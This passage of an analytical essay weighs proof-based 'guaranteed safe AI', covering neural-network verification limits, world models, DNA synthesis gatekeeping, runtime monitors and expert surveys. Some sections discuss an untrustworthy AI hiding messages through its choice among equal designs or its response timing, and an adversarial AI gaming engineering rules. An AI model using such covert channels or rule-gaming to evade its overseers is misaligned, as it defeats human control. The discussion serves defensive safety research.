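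Bastounis and colleagues then extend the result to more complicated definitions, measuring difficulty in *limits*. A problem needs one limit if a program can revise its answer until it settles on the right one, though nobody may be able to tell when it has settled. The halting problem needs one, because the program can answer "runs forever" and change its answer if the program being tested finishes. The equations above need two, and more complicated definitions need three or any larger number. Their phrase "any computational problem" means any problem that a fixed, finite number of limits can solve.

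The theorem assumes that the translator either faithfully translates each definition of this kind or reports that it can't be translated. It doesn't rule out a translator that sometimes returns "I don't know". Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy translator would have to do this in many cases.

Under the theorem, translating a description also includes finding out whether the thing described exists. Ordinary translation doesn't require this, since somebody can translate "the largest planet beyond Neptune" into French without knowing whether there is one. An AI could similarly write "such a number exists" as an explicit condition in Lean and tell the author that the condition still needs a proof. This would expose the text's hidden assumption, although Bastounis and colleagues might not count the result as a faithful translation.

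Most interesting questions about software are undecidable too, but people can still verify particular programs. As Amrollahi and colleagues point out, a proof only has to work for the program in question. The same applies to a single definition in a text.

A person working with the AI can't solve the halting problem either, but can explain what a text meant, rewrite an unclear definition or drop it. The theorem therefore puts little limit on everyday use, where the mistakes are mostly more ordinary. Lean users didn't need to solve an uncomputable problem to see that Meta's AI had mistranslated its textbooks. Bastounis and colleagues are more convincing when they warn that such mistakes will become extremely hard to catch as AI produces more and longer translations, because people have limited time to read them. More computing power could help find the cases worth asking the user about, but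 some choices, such as whether to count from zero or one, will still depend on what the user wants.

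## Do cheaper proofs bring guarantees for general AI systems closer?

Cheaper proofs help much more with the software around a general AI system than with the system itself. The main critics of guaranteed safe AI in 2024 objected that neural networks are too large to reason about and that nobody can describe the world well enough for a proof to guarantee what happens in it. Neither objection depended on AI remaining bad at proving theorems, and progress since then has done little to answer either, though proponents had good replies on some of the details.

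In a short talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued that many papers overstate what formal verification can do, though he likes the method. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests Python programs on random inputs. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) focused on the gap between mathematical models and physical events. Nora Ammann, who later took over ARIA's programme, replied to both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

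### Proving something about a neural network

Even a very small language model has a few billion weights, which Hatfield-Dodds said is far more than verification tools can usefully handle.

Suppose a network has one input, x, between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Another outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs. A verifier that bounds each neuron separately finds that each output lies between 0 and 1, so it bounds the sum between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two neurons are never active together, but the separate bounds leave out that fact.

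The verifier can get the right answer by checking negative and positive values of x separately. One neuron is always off in each half, so the sum can't exceed 1. But every split can double the number of cases, and 30 uncertain neurons can produce 2³⁰ of them, which is over a billion. Good verifiers calculate tighter ranges and choose their splits carefully, so they usually need far fewer cases, but the computation required still rises steeply for large networks.

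An annual competition shows what researchers now attempt. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 13 tools and the networks their developers could try to verify, including these:

| Network | Weights | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Controller, with a proof that it is stable | 275 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu, for avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
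| Two transformers that recognise images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifiers for a set of small pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 |

No proof in the competition could have covered a network with more than 138 million weights, and the proofs may have covered only smaller ones, because a tool scores nothing on a property it can't settle in time. A language model with 3 billion weights is about 22 times as large as that limit. It is also about 40,000 times as large as the larger transformer in the table, which is a closer comparison because language models are transformers too.

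The properties that verifiers prove are also modest, typically that small changes to one particular picture won't change the label a model gives it. Even a much faster verifier couldn't prove that a language model's advice is harmless, because nobody has a formal definition of harmless advice.

AI is already helping people build these tools. Researchers at Stony Brook University wrote the runner-up, vibecheck, with Claude Code over two months. It mostly combines known techniques, so it's better evidence that AI reduces the work of building tools than that AI has produced a method that avoids the growth in cases.

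Hatfield-Dodds also complained that some proofs treat a computer's numbers as exact. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0 instead of 1. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic can therefore be wrong about what the program does when it runs.

He said this makes the conclusions completely irrelevant, which is too strong if a proof leaves a safety margin larger than any possible rounding error. But many verifiers still assume exact arithmetic, and borderline results can depend on how the computer rounds. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when they checked counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample whose output meets the conditions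 only within a small tolerance still earns full points, but the organisers don't treat it as evidence against a tool that proved the property.

The proponents mostly concede the point about large networks. Ammann largely agrees that their weights are intractable, but says that guaranteed safe AI tries to prove things about the world model, which might contain small networks, and not about those weights. Omohundro, commenting on the same post, agrees that verifying transformers directly probably isn't practical. He would instead put a gatekeeper between the network and the world and verify each action.

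Tegmark instead proposes extracting the algorithm from the network. His group's software analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers, wrote a Python program that did the same thing, and proved in Dafny that the program could add any numbers, including ones outside the training data. He called this a toy example. The proof covers the Python program, so people would have to use that program instead of the network to benefit from it.

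### Does a world model only move the problem?

A gatekeeper avoids reasoning about billions of weights, but it needs a world model to predict what an action would do. Hatfield-Dodds said this doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather researchers asked directly what could go wrong and why.

Dickson illustrates the gap with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check that bugs in the landing software wouldn't make it fail. Their proofs didn't cover the atmosphere, the parachute or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, according to one analysis. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

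Dickson also believed that proponents were promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues doesn't require a zero failure rate, because a safety specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. That corrects Dickson's description, but proving that the risk is below 1% requires a trustworthy model just as much as proving that it's zero.

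Ammann's better reply is that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model of a machine might consist only of the claim that its temperature stays below 50 degrees. This doesn't give the exact temperature at any particular time or require complete data about how the machine started, but if it's true, and the machine is safe below 50 degrees, it's enough for a guarantee. A model that allows for everything that can happen, and perhaps some things that can't, is called a *sound overapproximation*.

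This answers Dickson's argument that a guarantee needs detailed measurements of its starting point. He pointed out that Google scientists needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map a millionth of a human brain, but we can put an upper limit on a car's speed without mapping the driver's brain.

The difficulty is finding bounds that are both true and useful. For example, "the machine stays below 10,000 degrees" is almost certainly true, but it doesn't rule out a fire. Ammann's example of a good simplified model comes from a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot. Its developers represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, which worked well enough for the robot to beat most human players. Ammann acknowledges that nobody has proved how far this model can be from the truth, so the example is evidence that simple models can work well, but not that they can support guarantees.

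Omohundro answered Dickson with the example of bridges. Engineers have precise rules for building them, and most stand for a very long time. An AI could design a bridge and prove that it follows every rule, so nobody would have to trust the designer. One reader objected that the rules are written for engineers who want the bridge to stay up. An AI that wanted it to collapse could look for a design that obeyed the rules and still fell down. Omohundro accepted that current engineering practice isn't robust against powerful adversaries and argued for much stricter models. AI theorem proving makes it easier to show that a design follows the rules, but it also makes it more important that the rules cover what an adversary might try.

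By July 2026 Dalrymple was describing world models in a way that avoids some of these problems. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a world model might help someone prove that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, but that it isn't a simulator and can't predict the weather in 15 years. The proof could be too complicated for anyone to follow, as long as people had checked the scientific assumptions behind it. He thinks this checking might take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, helped by AI.

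He also sees a role for neural networks in proposing solutions to equations that may be short but very hard to solve, such as one for how air moves. Anyone could then put the proposed solution into the equation and measure how badly it fits. This works well when small errors stay small, but errors that double every two days grow about a thousandfold in 20 days and a millionfold in 40. Ammann therefore recommends the approach for areas that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

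Commenting on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration. He also thought that monitoring a system for surprises would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. That criticism is weak, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and operators would need monitoring to discover that it's wrong. His request for a demonstration was fair. Another commenter replied that the proposal was less than a year old, but in July 2026 Dalrymple still had no world-modelling tools that anyone could try.

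Dickson had already accepted that AI would probably get better at proving theorems, and the proofs of 2026 confirm that it did. He doubted that AI would help enough with modelling and specification, because many human experts had spent decades on these problems and human-level AI would only add more experts. The xv6 project, in which AI helped to specify an operating system, is some evidence against his doubt, but people already understood that system far better than they understand a cell or a society.

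### DNA synthesis as a test case

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) considered a scenario from the Center for AI Safety in which terrorists use AI to design a deadly virus and hire a laboratory to make its DNA. They wanted proofs to stop the attack at every stage. AI systems would produce only biochemical designs that were "provably safe for humans", and DNA synthesis machines wouldn't operate without a proof of safety.

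Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean that a machine would have to prove each sequence harmless, and said it would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Read literally, the formal statement might be:

> For every sequence the machine makes, and every way of using it, no person comes to harm.

Before trying to prove this, someone would have to define "harm" and "use", and describe how any piece of DNA could affect a human body. Dickson thought that would take a complete physical simulation. In 2022, researchers simulated a single very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and a year contains about 26,000 periods of 20 minutes, so simulating one person for one year would be about 10¹⁸ times as much work, even ignoring the greater complexity of human cells.

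Ammann replied that a guarantee doesn't need so much detail. A virus can infect people only if it can get into their cells, so it might be enough to prove a narrower claim:

> No protein that the sequence codes for can get a virus into a human cell.

The test would model how each protein that the virus makes interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of that surface. A virus with 10 proteins and cells with 5,000 would give 50,000 pairs to check. The test would be cautious enough to reject some useful gene therapies too. Ammann suggests developing antibodies against the dangerous proteins and refusing to make any protein that no antibody works against, but admits that the scheme is beyond current abilities.

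This is much more manageable than simulating a body, but the statement no longer means "safe". As Dickson points out, somebody could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to put a harmful sequence directly into a cell. Modelling the proteins accurately enough would also take experiments, which a theorem prover can't replace.

Omohundro later said that he and Tegmark had meant something simpler. In a comment on Ammann's post, he explained that they assumed a list of safe sequences, perhaps from a biosafety board, and wanted to stop a rogue AI from making anything else:

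> If the machine makes a sequence, that sequence is on the approved list.

The 2023 passage doesn't mention a list, so Hatfield-Dodds's reading was reasonable. But the version with a list is much more practical. The proof has to cover the software that reads an order, compares it with the list and controls the machine, and AI is getting much better at this kind of proof.

| What "safe" means | What people have to supply | What better proof search adds |
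|---|---|---|
| No use of the sequence harms anyone | A definition of harm, and a model of people and their bodies | Very little until those exist |
| The sequence can't get a virus into a cell | Reliable models of how proteins interact | Proofs that the models rule out entry |
| The machine makes only approved sequences | The list, and a model of the machine | A proof that the software obeys the list |

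The board now has to make the biological judgement that was previously part of the proof. It has to decide which sequences are safe, taking into account what people could make by combining them, and update the list when researchers need something new.

A list of banned sequences would interfere less with research, and one of Dickson's readers pointed out that Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested machines that can't make certain pathogens. A sequence of 1,000 letters has 3,000 variants that differ from it by one letter and about 4.5 million that differ by two. Software can easily block all of these, but whether it should block more distant variants depends on biology.

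Dickson also asks how a buyer can know that a physical machine matches the one the proof describes, since it might have a manufacturing fault or a secret back door. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication, which could show that a certificate belongs to a particular device and that nobody has altered it. This still requires trust in the device's hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's secret keys, but they note that an attacker could deliberately trigger the sensors to disable the machine. They list proofs of tamper detection among the unsolved problems.

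### The appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro also give a general argument for relying on proofs. They use Gödel's completeness theorem, which they describe as showing that any statement true in all models has a proof. Because computers have a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

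The completeness theorem concerns *first-order logic*, a standard language for statements about all or some objects of a given kind. A "model" here is any real or imaginary situation in which the chosen axioms are true, not a world model in the sense used in guaranteed safe AI. By the theorem, any statement that is true in every model can be proved from the axioms. If a statement can't be proved, it is false in at least one model, but that model may be imaginary.

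The DNA machine makes this easier to see. Take two axioms:

1. Every sequence the machine makes is on the approved list.
2. Every sequence on the approved list is harmless.

The two axioms together imply in one step that every sequence the machine makes is harmless. Without the second axiom, there's no proof. The completeness theorem then implies that the first axiom is compatible with some imaginary list that contains a harmful sequence, but not that the real list contains one. Adding the second axiom back restores the proof, but only biologists can find out whether that axiom is true.

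The argument is stronger when the axioms describe every possible state and step of a computer. A safety property either holds in every state such a computer can reach or fails in at least one, so if it holds, it has a proof. In the worst case, the proof might have to go through the states one by one, and a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. A clever argument can often avoid most of that work, and AI may be good at finding one, but Gödel's theorem doesn't guarantee that a short proof exists. The theorem also doesn't cover the people and objects outside the computer.

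Omohundro argues that physics already supplies axioms for everyday life, because the known laws cover everything in ordinary human experience. Even if he's right, nobody can calculate from those laws whether a new protein will make a person ill. Engineers and biologists use simpler theories and learn by measurement where those theories work.

In his comment on Ammann's post, he made the more careful claim that a complex system without a safety proof is *very likely* to be unsafe against powerful AI. The long history of security holes in unverified software supports this empirical prediction, which doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem.

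Other theoretical arguments point the opposite way. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour through software, data and rules faces fundamental limits. One result in progress is that even simplified versions of the problem of an AI verifying the meaning of its own output are NP-complete, so a proposed answer is easy to check but probably no method can find one quickly in every case. This is a weak reason for pessimism about proofs in particular, because AI has become good at many searches that are intractable in the worst case. Young's arguments from information theory and physical engineering concern the link between a specification and the world, which better search doesn't address.

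### Verified tools and general AI

Some proponents would avoid the problem by using AI to write verified tools and deploying those in place of general AI. Hatfield-Dodds likes verified tools but gives two reasons they can't replace work on AI safety. First, handwritten or AI-written programs won't match machine learning at the tasks it does best, so companies will keep using neural networks for those. Second, a tool that answers questions is easy to turn into an agent, because someone can ask it for the best next action, send that action to a robot, and repeat.

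Tegmark and Omohundro argued that replacing neural networks with code needn't reduce performance. In their view, networks are powerful because they're good at *learning*, and once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary software can run it just as efficiently. This may be right for addition, but nobody has shown that it holds for translation or conversation, where the algorithm may be too complicated to extract.

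Omohundro responded to the concern about turning tools into agents by saying that people should accept only formal solutions with proofs and build infrastructure that AI can't subvert. He acknowledged that small models running on phones might soon be able to do harm, so his answer depends on securing a great deal of infrastructure.

Events have mostly supported Hatfield-Dodds here. A team of general-purpose agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, and ARIA dropped its plan for specialized AI. People can still put general-purpose models in a container and accept only verified output, but developers also offer these models for work that has no specification.

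The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Ammann doesn't think the approach is promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. Dickson had used chatbots as one of his main examples, arguing that even a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood areas when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary.

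Another reader asked Ammann how anyone would write a cautious model of human psychology, or specify that an AI won't exploit it. A third suggested assuming that people are safe as long as they receive fewer than some number of bits of information from the AI, but nobody knows what that number would be.

### Where cheap proofs do help

Donaldson's Keystone project aims to prove that the software serving a language model to many users carries out the model's calculations correctly. It does not try to prove that the model behaves well. A language model writes text one token at a time, calculating each token from its weights and the earlier text. This calculation has an exact mathematical definition, which is unusual for such a large piece of software.

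Fast serving software is much more complicated than the definition. It splits its working memory into blocks and moves them around. When two requests start with the same text, it can reuse the results for that part. It processes many requests together, adding new ones as others finish. A mistake in any of these shortcuts could give one customer text that belongs to another, or let one request stop the service for everyone. The proof would show that the shortcuts don't change the answer.

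Rounding will probably complicate the specification, because processing requests in different groups can change the order of additions and therefore the rounded result. The team would have to prescribe an order or decide how much difference to allow. Experts can make that technical choice without having to define harm. But if the model gives dangerous advice, the verified server will deliver it unchanged.

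Isolation between customers also has a clear mathematical meaning. If two runs of a cloud computer differ only in customer A's private data, and customer B sees the same results in both, B can't have learned anything about that data. The specification has to state whether "results" includes side channels such as timing. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, accepts that Amazon's proofs stop one customer from breaking into another's container, but he told Dalrymple that he still struggled to see how a growing collection of such proofs could make society as a whole safe.

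Dalrymple answered that people could use proofs to keep systems narrow. His example was a highly automated factory that makes protective masks during an epidemic. He would verify that the factory's robots make only masks, so nobody has to worry that they're making drones, but he wouldn't try to verify that a genetic sequence isn't a virus. Verifying what the robots make is a much smaller aim than proving DNA safe for humans, and it needs a model of a factory instead of human biology.

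Firewalls are simpler still. A firewall's specification might be:

> The firewall passes a message if, and only if, the rules allow it.

A proof about a firewall should show that it blocks forbidden messages and passes allowed ones, since a firewall that blocks everything would meet the first requirement. AI can help prove both properties for fast, complicated code. The firewall's owners still have to choose good rules, and an attacker who can send an allowed message may still trick the person who reads it.

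For control systems, Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, in which an advanced AI controls the system and a simple controller serves as backup. Before each action, a monitor checks whether the backup could still make the system safe afterwards. If it couldn't, the backup takes over immediately. Each check covers only a step or two, but together the checks can keep the system safe indefinitely, provided the model is right. This is a good answer to Dickson's claim that guarantees will cover only short periods.

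Suppose the AI drives a car towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup can only brake. The distance needed to stop is:

> stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

The car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and the AI proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared for half a second. The car would cover 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres per second. If it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it would then need another 44.1 metres to stop. The monitor should therefore allow the acceleration only if the obstacle is more than about 54 metres away.

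The proof doesn't depend on how the AI works, so it doesn't have to cover the AI's billions of weights. But on an icy road where the car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it would need about 120 metres to stop. The braking rate is part of the world model, and if the model assumed stronger braking, the proof would still be valid but the car wouldn't stop in time. The monitor also needs to know where the obstacle is. If it relies on a neural network to recognise a pedestrian, that network would have to be verified too, which is difficult.

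### How much work has a complete specification?

A commenter on Ammann's post asked what fraction of economically valuable work consists of tasks where people could prove both that an answer is correct and that it's the only one. The closest thing to an answer is Dalrymple's estimate of 5–12% of GDP, which he gave The Cognitive Revolution about a year and a half later. Using Tegmark and Omohundro's figure of $105 trillion for world GDP in 2023, that would be about $5–13 trillion a year.

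The answer has to be unique so that an untrustworthy AI can't hide a message in its choice. If a million designs for a mask are equally good, choosing one of them can convey about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Dalrymple would remove the choice by adding perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as preferring the smoothest shape and then the most even curvature. The AI could then only give the best design or refuse to answer, which conveys at most one bit.

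Better proof search would help a great deal here, because proving that no other design is better can be much harder than finding a good one. But it wouldn't close every channel, because, as another reader noted, an AI might communicate through how long it takes to answer. If an observer can distinguish 1,000 different delays, one answer can carry about 10 extra bits, so the container would also have to control when it releases answers.

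The 5–12% figure is Dalrymple's guess, and he didn't explain how he arrived at it. It covers tasks for which people could write a complete specification if they had enough time.

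## Does a researcher's field explain how far they were persuaded?

A researcher's field probably doesn't explain much of how far they were persuaded. Researchers in the same field disagree about proof-based safety, and part of the apparent disagreement between fields arises because formal-methods researchers mostly talk about software, while AI safety researchers often mean AI systems themselves. The evidence for this is thin, consisting of public statements and a few surveys on related questions. No survey seems to have asked the same people, before and after the advances of 2025 and 2026, what they thought of formal verification, AI provers or provable safety.

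### What surveys have measured

The most relevant survey ranks research priorities. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate areas of technical work on making AI reliable and secure, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose areas they knew well and scored each from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Importance was defined as whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, and tractability as whether another $10 million over two years would bring significant progress.

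"Formal verification of AI systems" came 54th of the 76 areas that received enough ratings, with averages of 3.82 for importance and 3.09 for tractability. Monitoring AI agents came 4th, with 4.67 and 4.22. But only 11 people rated formal verification, and if one of them had scored it two points higher on both questions, it would have come 44th.

A related area, "Building verifiable and robust AI architectures", came 45th and divided respondents more than any other. The published averages and variances are enough to reconstruct most of its 12 ratings. For tractability, five people gave the top score and three gave the lowest. For importance, seven or eight gave the top score, three or four gave a 1 or a 2, and nobody was neutral. Importance averaged 3.92, even though at most two people gave it a 4.

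O'Brien and colleagues don't report ratings by field, so their results can't show whether that split followed people's fields. Of the respondents who gave their expertise, 84% chose either machine learning or computer science and engineering. The second category would include most formal-methods researchers along with everybody else in computing. The survey closed before most of the progress in AI theorem proving, so it can serve only as a baseline.

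Older surveys of people who use formal methods have the same limitation. Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020), in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, asked 130 prominent experts 30 questions about the field's past, present and future. *Lessons for Interactive Theorem Proving Researchers from a Survey of Coq Users* analyses 466 responses from February 2022, mostly about tools and features. Nobody seems to have asked either group the same questions again since AI became good at proofs.

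For *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) surveyed 31 people in late 2025, recruiting mainly through mailing lists and the social network X. How much respondents used AI had little to do with their experience of mathematics or formalization, or with whether they had contributed to Mathlib. Of the 27 who gave a usable answer about the role they wanted AI to play, 4 never wanted to use it and 18 wanted to keep high-level control. This suggests that expertise doesn't determine attitudes even within one community, but the sample is tiny and the questions were about working habits.

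Early-career mathematicians have reacted much more strongly. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs between 17 September and 8 October 2026. In the survey, 69.9% said the previous couple of months had reduced their chances of staying in academic mathematics. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI released its 722 papers. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. They recorded respondents' fields but didn't break down the answers by field. They also asked about careers and research, not about making AI safe, and someone could reconsider a career because of AI's proofs without concluding anything about provable safety.

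Only one of the recent surveys went back to the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks a fixed group for forecasts about AI. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) answered the same question in mid-2025 and again in April or May 2026. The question was how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

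The panel also provides the best evidence against a strong effect of field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy. Individual forecasters still disagreed considerably. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the total variance in forecasts to differences between individuals, and the rest to each person's own uncertainty. But the panel puts all computer scientists in one group, and the published results don't include a question about verification, so formal-methods and machine-learning researchers could still differ on that subject.

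### What public statements can show

Without a suitable survey, most of the evidence about changed views comes from people who chose to write or speak. Dated statements can show that a particular person changed their mind and what reasons they gave. Kevin Buzzard's statements from 2024 and 2026 are good evidence because he wrote the 2024 ones before he knew what would happen. Recollections are weaker evidence, since people may misremember what they used to think.

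Volunteered statements can't show how common a change of view is. On the panel's question about AI's impact, 74% of people stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. If those who rose were three times as likely to write about it as those who fell, readers would see about four people who had become more impressed for every one who had become less so, and would hear nothing from the majority who had hardly moved.

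Experts' impressions of their colleagues don't solve this problem. In *sloplib*, a discussion among Lean users, Buzzard (2026) had the impression that most of Mathlib's maintainers were horrified at the idea of letting AI write the library. That may be right, but nobody had counted. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about when computers might have minds, experts in AI research and policy were asked to guess their own group's median forecast. Their average guess was 32%, but the actual median was 50%.

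### How people can agree about proofs and disagree about safety

Two people can accept exactly the same facts about AI's progress in theorem proving and draw very different conclusions from them. A verified system is useful only if several steps all succeed, so one can multiply the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones have succeeded:

> P(success) = P(specification) × P(world model) × P(proof) × P(adoption)

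The figures below are invented. They compare a guarantee for a general AI system with a proof about a single software component, such as a firewall.

| Step | General AI guarantee | Software component |
|---|---|---|
| People write a good specification | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| They have a good enough world model | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Somebody finds a proof | 0.2, rising to 0.9 | 0.2, rising to 0.9 |
| People adopt the result | 0.3 | 0.5 |
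| **Chance of success** | **0.24%, rising to 1.08%** | **7.2%, rising to 32.4%** |

Better provers multiply both chances by 4.5, but this raises the component's chance by 25.2 percentage points and the general guarantee's by only 0.84. Even if a proof were certain, the general guarantee would have just a 1.2% chance, because the other three steps would still be unlikely.

Some people could still reasonably prefer a guarantee for general AI, because it would be worth far more than a verified firewall. With these figures, better provers add more expected value to the general guarantee if its success is worth more than 30 times as much as the firewall's. Somebody who thinks the guarantee could prevent human extinction may well believe it is.

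The result is also very sensitive to the guesses. If the general guarantee's other three probabilities were twice as high, its chance with good provers would be 8.64% instead of 1.08%. The steps affect one another, too. The researchers who verified xv6 found mistakes in their specifications by having AI try to prove them, so better provers may also make a good specification more likely.

### Different targets

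The calculation suggests asking what people are trying to prove before asking what field they belong to. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists proofs about AI-written code and containment measures among the promising methods, but holds that current methods can't give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems will behave. A person can consistently be enthusiastic about proofs of the first kind and doubtful about proving how an advanced system will behave.

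Alastair Donaldson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds are a good test because both know formal verification well and have built successful tools for random testing. If background decided their views, they should roughly agree. Donaldson is now hopeful about formal methods, while Hatfield-Dodds called formal verification overrated. But Donaldson discusses only software, whereas Hatfield-Dodds was criticising plans to make AI safe, and still wanted formal verification in a portfolio of methods. They could probably agree on most of the figures in the table.

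Hatfield-Dodds also spoke two years before Donaldson wrote. He gave his talk in October 2024, so it can't show whether the proofs of 2026 persuaded him.

Researchers who share both a field and a target can still disagree widely about how likely the middle steps are to work. Formal-methods researchers Sanjit Seshia and Clark Barrett co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, but Quinn Dougherty, who also works on formal methods, doesn't believe anyone could specify good behaviour and prove that an AI meets it. Nora Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds both work on AI safety and disagree about whether world models can be good enough.

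### Experience of writing specifications

One possible reason is that some people have found specifications harder to write than others have. Hall argued in a well-known article that the mathematics needed for specification is easy and that any practising engineer should know it. Donaldson (2026) discusses this article in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* and has found specifications harder than that. People within formal methods therefore disagree about the step that matters most once proofs are easy to produce. In the invented example, lowering the component's chance of a good specification from 0.8 to 0.2 cuts the benefit of better provers from 25.2 percentage points to 6.3.

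Hatfield-Dodds's experience fits this explanation too. He distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the program and the real world, and he sees a substantial gap at each step. His testing tool, Hypothesis, doesn't require a full specification. A programmer states a property that should always hold, and the tool looks for inputs that break it. He estimates that about a million developers use it. Someone who has spent years helping programmers manage without full specifications may be especially aware of how much work such specifications take. It's also possible that he built the tool because he already held that view.

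The interviews by Brugger and colleagues suggest that practitioners' hopes for AI also varied. Eight of the 29 people whose interviews they analysed looked forward to AI help with specifications or proofs, and one thought it could "change the cost-benefit landscape". The researchers had no set question about AI, so the other 21 weren't necessarily pessimistic.

### Expectations about timing

A plan that takes 20 years has little value to someone who expects extremely dangerous AI in two. In the calculation, shorter timelines lower the chances that a world model will be ready and that people will adopt the result before they need it. David Dalrymple reasoned this way when he judged his original plan too slow, even though it was on schedule.

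But short timelines can also make verification look more urgent, as they did for Max von Hippel. So we can't predict how someone's timeline will affect their opinion without also knowing how long they think the work will take.

Expectations about timing do vary widely. Assuming AI matches strong professionals at nearly all desk work this century, the panel's median expert in spring 2026 expected this by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

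Forecasters were especially surprised by AI's progress in mathematics. In August and September 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). OpenAI announced its proof for one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, about a year later, and the proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November 2026. Someone who had expected to wait until the 2030s had good reason to revise their view of AI provers, but much less reason to revise their estimate of the chance of a good world model.

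### Who speaks, and who has something to gain

Who gets heard or surveyed probably affects how united each field looks. Brandenberger and colleagues started their survey because the leading voices on AI in mathematics were famous mathematicians with secure jobs, while students and postdocs had more at stake. In formal methods, some sceptics have left the field. When Donaldson was at Oxford, a colleague who worked on formal methods told him, "if you want to have impact, change field", and he largely did, for about a decade. Surveys of people who still use verification leave out those who gave up on it for good.

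People who stay often have a personal stake. Brugger and colleagues acknowledge that many of their interviewees build verification tools and may therefore be too positive about them, though one interviewee called verification "ridiculously expensive". Donaldson has funding from ARIA, von Hippel co-founded a start-up, and Arnaud Spiwack's company sells verification services, yet all three describe serious limits. A financial interest may affect which problems people emphasise, since a company that sells expertise benefits if specifications remain difficult.

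Self-interest poorly explains some of the clearest changes of view. Buzzard had a grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem and was mostly excited when AI did it first. Dalrymple gave up the machine-learning part of his own programme. Neither response protected an existing project, though both men may have gained credibility by admitting that things had changed.

### Changes of view that had little to do with proofs

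Dalrymple's case also shows why changes in views about proofs and about safety need separate explanations. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, partly because current models seemed better aligned with human aims than he had expected.

Other researchers in the same article became more hopeful for similar reasons, and none of them mentioned theorem proving. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December because he saw no point in more speculative work on alignment. He thinks models learn a good deal about human values from human writing, and that developers can make mistakes and learn from them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said basic methods for overseeing AI had worked better than he expected, though he thinks much will break down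 once models are far beyond human ability.

Dalrymple became less confident that governments would cooperate on his original plan. In the invented example, suppose the chance of a proof for general AI rises from 0.2 to 0.9, but the chance of adoption falls from 0.3 to 0.05. The overall chance of success drops from 0.24% to 0.18%. So someone could accept all of AI's progress in mathematics and still become less confident in a general guarantee, for reasons unrelated to their field.
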